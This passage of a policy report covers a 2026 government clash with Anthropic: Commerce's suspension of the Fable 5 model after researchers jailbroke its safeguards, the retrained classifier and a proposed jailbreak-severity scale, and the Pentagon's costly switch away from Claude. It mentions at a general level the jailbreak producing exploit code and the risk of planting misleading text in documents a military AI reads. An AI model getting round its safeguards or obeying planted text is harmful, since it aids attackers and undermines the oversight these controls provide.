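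On Friday the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models, and Commerce gave it 90 minutes. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and barred all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using either model. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, as Fortune (2026) also reported. Lutnick also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026).

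Anthropic thought the government had overreacted. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, said that the jailbreak had uncovered a few minor, already known software flaws, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

Anthropic's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), discloses that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. But every other model that Anthropic later tried on the same task could do it, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. If that is right, an attacker gained almost nothing from the jailbreak.

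Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, and the government has defended the order only in general terms. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", S&P Global (2026) reported. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department. Yet by Anthropic's account, CAISI's researchers tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

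The officials' best defence is probably that they did not have those test results on 12 June. They knew that Anthropic considered the model too dangerous to release without safeguards, and that someone had got past a safeguard within days. A short halt while they found out how bad the problem was could have been reasonable, even if it turned out to be minor. It is harder to see why they needed a 90-minute deadline.

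### How an export control shut down a model at home

American export rules cover giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, which is called a "deemed export". If an engineer in Texas shows controlled designs to an Indian colleague in the same office, the law may treat this as sending the designs to India.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which the department privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. He did not have to publish a rule first. Kessler told Congress that these letters do not require formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which normally review licence applications.

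Lutnick's ban did not apply to American citizens or lawful residents, so they could legally have kept using Fable 5. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality in real time, and a mistake might have been a crime. It therefore switched both models off for everyone but kept its older models available.

It is unclear whether the law reaches this far. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone who sends Fable 5 a question gets an answer but never sees the model itself. The department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and it said in 2016 that potential access alone to a technology does not count as releasing it.

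The government could reply that a rival can train a copy of a model on its answers to a huge number of questions, a practice known as distillation. Anthropic has accused foreign companies of doing this. The essay answers that the deemed-export rule exempts finished programs even though engineers can, with difficulty, work backwards from them to the source code.

The essay also notes that Lutnick's letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in a limited set of countries, including Russia and China, but applied the ban to every foreign national. People in Canada, for example, lost access too.

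Other lawyers were less sceptical. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) called the legal authority plausible but the facts murky. Rozenshtein has also suggested that a model's individual answers might count as controlled technology if they help someone build a controlled item. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June, but Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which probably made a ruling on the main question less likely.

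### What changed before 1 July

Anthropic worked with the government to train a better classifier, or automatic filter, for Fable 5. The company reports that the new classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. An older model, Opus 4.8, handles the requests it blocks. However, the new classifier also blocks more harmless programming work.

Anthropic already blocked many harmless requests on purpose, so that someone who got past its safeguards would still be some way from anything dangerous. In the company's view, Amazon's researchers had got past them and reached only ordinary defensive work. Anthropic worries more about a "universal" jailbreak, which would open up a whole range of dangerous abilities. Nobody had found one for Fable 5 by the end of June.

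The industry had no agreed scale for how serious a jailbreak was, which may help explain why Anthropic and the government saw this one so differently. Anthropic is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate jailbreaks by how much they add to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much work an attacker would still have to do, and how easily people could learn them. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score very low on the first of these. It might score higher on the last two if the jailbreak was simple.

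Lutnick lifted the restrictions in two stages. Mythos 5 came back first, on 26 June, while Fable 5 remained unavailable, as Constantin (2026) reported in *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, but the government knew who would be using it, whereas almost anyone could sign up for Fable 5. The order of release suggests that officials were mainly worried about who would use the models.

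On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls completely, citing his department's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In export control, diversion means a product reaching someone who should not have it. Access to Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic also promised to give government officials earlier access to its most powerful models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It described these promises as a mixture of existing work and new proposals, and did not say whether Lutnick had insisted on any of them. They may have mattered more than the classifier. If weaker models could already do everything in Amazon's report, blocking one technique in Fable 5 made the world only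 slightly safer, while the promises gave officials a much better chance of testing the next model before its release.

### The voluntary review Trump had just ordered

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, Trump had signed an executive order on just this problem, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He gave officials 60 days to set up a system with three main parts:

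- The government would run classified tests of what AI models can do in cyberattacks. The NSA's director would decide which models were powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models".
- Developers could choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
- The government and the developer would together choose the partners that got early access.

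Trump added that that part of the order did not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing AI models. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days of access, according to Lawfare. Some critics had feared that a voluntary review would become compulsory. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the final version.

On 8 June, Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully require developers to get permission before releasing a model unless an existing law allowed it or Congress passed a new one. Four days later, Lutnick used export control law to restrict Anthropic's newest models.

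The new review did not yet exist when Anthropic launched Fable 5, so the company had not evaded it. Anthropic says it spent the weeks before the launch testing the model's safeguards with the US government, a British government institute and private testers. A source familiar with the company told Nolan that nobody in the government had warned Anthropic beforehand that Fable 5 might be a national security threat.

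OpenAI had a similar experience, though its case did not involve an export control. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch but the government had asked for a limited one. The administration approved a wide release in early July.

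Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, believes that these events together amount to a licensing system. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which the Center published in August, argued that no single step created a licence, but that a company that has watched the government pull a competitor's model will find it hard to refuse a request. Conner accepted that the action against Anthropic might have been legitimate in itself. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for Lawfare, Conner (2026) noted that the administration had still not published its voluntary framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered.

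Some people on the right agreed with him about the licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion on the day of OpenAI's limited release.

Kessler gave the best evidence for this view when he told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in Trump's executive order. Developers may still be free to refuse, but in practice the arrangement seems to work as a licence, without the usual clarity about what applicants have to show. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, called the system "opaque, almost vibes-based", PYMNTS reported.

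### Does the order support Hegseth?

The best argument Hegseth could make is that Anthropic should not expect the military to defer to its view of what is safe. In the contract dispute, Amodei had argued that the company that trains a model is well placed to know where it fails. Then, after thousands of hours of testing, Anthropic released a model that it thought would be dangerous without safeguards, and Amazon's researchers found a gap in those safeguards within days. Hegseth could add that a second department, which had no part in the dispute, had now found a national security problem with Anthropic's products.

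Michael had warned in his March memo that AI models are easy to manipulate. If a researcher can get around Fable 5's safeguards with prompts, an enemy might be able to manipulate a model that sorts intelligence for the Pentagon, perhaps by planting misleading text in the documents it reads.

These points have some force, but less than they first appear to. Anthropic had said at launch that people would probably find narrow jailbreaks, so finding one does not show that the company was overconfident. Every other company's models have the same weakness, including those the Pentagon bought to replace Claude.

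The second department may not have acted fully independently either. Nolan reported that the Pentagon's quarrel had deepened hostility to Anthropic among Trump's technology officials and helped create the conditions for the order. If that hostility made Lutnick's response harsher, Hegseth would be citing a consequence of his own dispute as proof that he had been right about it. There is no direct evidence that it did, and the request to OpenAI suggests that officials were worried about powerful hacking models in general, which is not a reason to exclude Anthropic in particular.

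The main difficulty for Hegseth is that the two actions dealt with different problems:

| | Pentagon's designations, March | Commerce's order, June |
|---|---|---|
| Who might do harm | Anthropic | Foreign users of its models |
| Complaint about the limits on Claude | Too strict for the military | Too easy for the public to get round |
| What the government restricted | The Pentagon's purchases and its contractors' work | Foreign nationals' access to two models |
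| How long it lasted | One designation is still in force | 18 days |

The government can make both complaints without hypocrisy. It can want tight limits on how the public uses a hacking tool and none on how its own forces use it, just as it lets soldiers carry weapons that civilians cannot buy. But neither complaint supports the other. Lutnick could be right about foreign hackers without Anthropic being any more likely to sabotage a military system.

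One of the Pentagon's fears, according to Michael, was that a guardrail would stop Claude in the middle of an operation. The jailbreak slightly weakens that concern, because a guardrail that users can get past with prompts gives the supplier less of a veto, although no commander would want to have to do this during a battle.

If a government limit on a company's new model were reason enough for the Pentagon not to buy from that company, as Hegseth's reasoning implied, the Pentagon would also have had to reconsider OpenAI, which already had a classified agreement. Hegseth might answer that OpenAI accepted its limit before launch, while Lutnick had to force one on Anthropic afterwards. But Nolan's source said that Anthropic had received no warning of a limit before its own launch.

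On 13 June the order was less than a day old. An official might reasonably have found it alarming, and Hegseth could not have known how quickly Lutnick would withdraw it. By the end of the month, Commerce was satisfied with Anthropic's changes, and Anthropic had promised the government earlier access to its most powerful models. Under Trump's executive order, the NSA's director decides which of those models need special handling. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so Hegseth's department could end up examining Anthropic's newest models before almost anyone else while refusing to buy them.

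## Did the Pentagon stop using Claude, and what did the exclusion cost?

The Pentagon was still using Claude when Hegseth wrote that he had kicked Anthropic out of the building, but by September 2026 it had moved most of its classified work off the model. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the department announced on X on 15 June that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models. Up to a third therefore still depended on Claude.

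### What was left in June

A workflow could be one analyst's tool for summarising reports or a system that a whole command relies on, so the Pentagon's figure doesn't show how important the remaining third was. The most important system was probably Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for managing military operations. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) describes Claude as deeply built into Maven.

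According to Vincent, Emil Michael told reporters on 10 September that all the Maven and Palantir work had moved "months ago". Michael gave no date, so Maven may have stopped using Claude shortly before or after Hegseth's post. Tech Times reported on 8 June that the choice of replacement was still unsettled, but it relied on a Bloomberg report from 21 May.

*Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that some offices of the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, even gained access to Mythos 5 before losing it in June. Anthropic released that model three months after the Pentagon's removal order.

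Hegseth's post was accurate if he meant the company and not its software. He had cancelled Anthropic's own agreement in March, and the designation in force kept it from winning new Pentagon work. But Claude had mostly reached the military inside other companies' products, so cancelling Anthropic's contract did little to remove it.

### Claude in the war with Iran

The war began on 28 February, the day after Trump and Hegseth posted their orders, so the military entered it using a model its leaders had just told it to give up. On 17 March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, confirmed that US forces were using Anthropic's products in operations in Iran. He said it would take more than a month just to start the transition away from them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). If he was right, Claude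 remained in use there until at least mid-April.

It is less clear what Claude did. CBS News had reported that it mostly sifted intelligence reports, while Tech Times mentions its reported use in systems that supported recent strikes. Both could be true, because a model that ranks reports for an officer can influence what the officer attacks without suggesting a target.

One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian city of Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, from November 2026, describes press reports in which US officials blamed the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. It adds that Maven helped US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The Pentagon had not released its findings on the school by 26 November.

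Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web. His answer fits Anthropic's account in court that it cannot see what the military asks Claude, and it means the public will probably have to wait for the Pentagon to explain what happened.

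Neither side's position in the contract dispute would have prevented this kind of mistake. Anthropic's restriction covered only fully autonomous weapons, so it allowed an officer to approve a strike after reading Claude's summary. Replacing Claude with another company's model does not help much, because an officer can also trust ChatGPT too readily.

### Why replacing a model takes months

OpenAI announced its agreement for classified networks within hours of Hegseth's February post. Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes it as a deal to effectively replace Claude with ChatGPT. OpenAI later amended the terms, and Sam Altman admitted he should not have rushed a deal that "looked opportunistic and sloppy."

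The Pentagon then had to find out which models suited its work. In early March it gave 25 "power users" models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to see which they preferred, and the trial continued through the spring, according to Tech Times. A trial like this can show which model people enjoy using, but it is less useful for finding rare mistakes, because a user may prefer a fluent answer without noticing that it is wrong.

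Once officials have chosen a model, engineers still have to fit it into each system. Imagine a tool that reads intelligence reports and puts enemy vehicles on a map. Its developers built it around Claude, and now they have to use a different model:

| What engineers have to redo | What might go wrong |
|---|---|
| Prompts, the written instructions they adjusted until Claude gave good results | The new model treats a rumour about a convoy as a confirmed sighting |
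| Integrations, the code that passes the model's answers to other software | The model writes coordinates in another format, and the vehicles don't appear on the map |
| Testing against reports with known answers | The model does well on short reports but misses vehicles in long ones |
| Security approval | Officials have not yet cleared the model, or the cloud service that runs it, for secret data |

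A failure at one stage can send the engineers back to an earlier one. For example, if the model misses vehicles in long reports, they may rewrite the prompt and then have to repeat all the tests. Several contractors may have built tools on the same model, and each has to do this work for its own tools. Stanley's estimate that it would take more than a month before the transition could start therefore seems reasonable.

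The Pentagon was also adding models to GenAI.mil, its unclassified platform. The platform had almost 1.7 million users by July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). That is more than half of the department's staff. Officials announced on 31 August that ChatGPT and xAI's Grok were joining Google's Gemini there (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). These additions gave staff more choice but did not replace Claude, which was not on GenAI.mil because talks to add it had failed.

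### Were the replacements any better?

Michael told reporters that the transition had "been great". According to Vincent, Michael said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok "way faster than both of them".

This is evidence that the replacements were usable and that the military could manage without Claude. But Michael had written the memo that justified the exclusion, so he had good reason to describe its results favourably. He gave no measurements, and speed matters little if the answers are worse. The comparison may also have been unfair to Claude. The Pentagon had little reason to install Anthropic's latest models on a system it was moving to other suppliers, so users were probably comparing a new ChatGPT with an older Claude.

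But another US official at the same conference, who pays for Claude at home, told Vincent that 20 minutes with it there produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official was mainly complaining about GenAI.mil, so the comparison doesn't prove that the Pentagon gave up a much better model. The platform had no API, a connection that lets other programs send requests to a model. The official could not use it inside an email inbox or build agents, which are AI programs that carry out a series of steps by themselves.

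Claude would have had the same limits if the Pentagon had put it on GenAI.mil under the same rules. The restrictions may also have differed between offices, since the platform's staff were teaching sailors in Hawaii to build agents in July. So the official's experience is better evidence about the Pentagon's software than about which company makes the best model.

The clearest gain was that the Pentagon no longer depended on one company. Michael called that dependence a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic". He said that if the only supplier had fallen behind its competitors, the troops would have been left with an inferior model. The department promised in its June announcement that it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider."

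This is a strong argument for adding OpenAI, Google and xAI, but a weak one for removing Anthropic, because the Pentagon could have added them and kept Anthropic too. Michael also said the leading company changes every month, perhaps every week. If he is right, Anthropic will sometimes be the leader, and the Pentagon has made it much harder to use Claude when that happens.

The exclusion probably also delayed new tools temporarily, because engineers had to spend time moving existing ones off Claude, some of it during a war. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an estimate of what the transition cost. Some of the work would have been necessary anyway, because a department that wants several suppliers has to make its systems work with more than one model.

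### What happened when the deadline came

The Pentagon restarted the 180 days in April, which extended its deadline from the start of September to 29 September. On 10 September Michael estimated that about 90% of the classified work had moved and said the rest was on track to finish by the end of the month. The Pentagon would have missed the original deadline for roughly a tenth of that work.

Michael's 90% is not directly comparable with the two-thirds from June, because he was answering a question about classified systems and the June announcement referred to AI workflows in general. The two figures suggest steady progress, but they can't show exactly how much the Pentagon moved over the summer.

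The Pentagon showed no sign of reconsidering. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reports that Michael publicly reaffirmed the designation in the first days of September. The appeals court's ruling on 25 September, four days before the new deadline, left the Pentagon free to finish the exclusion.

The Pentagon does not appear to have announced that it met the deadline, and it is not publicly known whether its chief information officer granted any exemptions. Most units would have struggled to qualify, because they had to show they had no viable alternative to Anthropic. Once Palantir had moved Maven to other models, an office using Claude for ordinary analysis could hardly claim that its own work could not be moved. An agency that wanted Mythos to find security flaws might have had a better case.

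By late 2026, the Pentagon had probably removed Claude from nearly all its classified systems. The exclusion may last even if Anthropic wins its request for a rehearing, because contractors have rebuilt their tools around other models and returning to Claude would mean repeating much of that work. A future defence secretary who wanted Anthropic back might therefore use its models only for new projects.

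### What contractors had to do

Some defence companies stopped using Claude within days of Hegseth's February post. Alexander Harstrick, managing partner of J2 Ventures, which invests in defence start-ups, told CNBC that ten of its companies had "backed off of their use of Claude for defense use cases" and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. He said most of his companies worked on large defence contracts and so interpreted the requirements very strictly.

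Even so, Harstrick mentioned only defence work, so these cautious companies may still have done less than Hegseth's post literally required.

In April, four technology trade associations told the Washington appeals court about wider disruption. Their brief, TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), describes "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray". Some of the associations' members had to re-engineer products to keep their Pentagon contracts. Others spent weeks trying to work out what the social media posts and the government's changing statements required of them.

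A contractor can usually find where its product sends questions to Claude, but it is much harder to know what to do about work Claude has already finished. Suppose a company sells the Army a program for tracking spare parts, and a programmer used Claude to write some of the code a year ago. The program runs without contacting or depending on Anthropic. But the standard contract clause covers anything the contractor uses "as part of the performance of" the contract, and a cautious lawyer might decide that this includes the old code.

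TechNet and the other associations complained that companies had no clear guidance on such cases. Rewriting the code would be expensive and would do little for security if the company's engineers had already checked it. But a contractor that kept the code and had to certify that it had removed Anthropic's products would be taking a legal risk.

The associations represent companies that want to avoid these costs, and their description does not show how large the costs were. The Pentagon may pay for part of the work, because contractors often charge customers for changes the customers order.

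### What Anthropic stood to lose

Anthropic told the US District Court for the Northern District of California that it expected to lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected with the Pentagon if the government could enforce everything it had ordered. In that case, the company also expected its total revenue for 2026 to fall by "multiple billions of dollars", according to the court.

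The Pentagon's contract was a small part of the money Anthropic risked losing, at most about $100 million a year on average. The rest had to come from other customers, who might leave because of Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, Trump's order to civilian agencies or the damage to Anthropic's reputation.

Before the injunction, over a hundred businesses asked Anthropic about the orders, and investors raised similar worries. One partner, which had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year, switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency that regulates medicines. The Pentagon's designation did not cover that work, but Trump's directive did.

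However, an inquiry doesn't necessarily mean a lost sale, and the partner may have kept using Claude for other clients. These examples show that the orders were frightening customers, but they don't confirm a loss of billions.

The government replied that Anthropic was doing well. Its lawyers pointed out that the company was still speaking freely, that its valuation had risen and that agencies had not yet terminated its federal contracts. GovCon Wire's *Anthropic Confidentially Files for Proposed IPO* reports that a funding round valued Anthropic at $965 billion.

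The orders may have hurt Anthropic even though its valuation rose. Anthropic sells mostly to businesses, and if those sales grow fast enough, investors will pay more for the company even while it loses government work. They might have paid more still without the dispute. David Linthicum, a technology analyst, told Roytburg that anyone investing in Anthropic faced regulatory risk, though he was speaking just after the June export order, which had switched off the company's newest models. He also thought Anthropic hurt itself most by getting into such a fight with the government.

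Judge Lin rejected the government's argument because her injunction had been protecting Anthropic since the spring. There was no evidence that Anthropic would avoid the losses if she lifted it. The government was also still defending its orders and had refused to agree to a permanent ban on them.

That answer is convincing for the measures she had blocked. But her injunction did not cover the designation under Section 4713, which already kept Claude out of contractors' work for the Pentagon. Anthropic's valuation rose while that designation was in force, so investors apparently thought the company could manage without the Pentagon. Trump's directive and Hegseth's commercial ban were probably a greater danger to its business than the designation.
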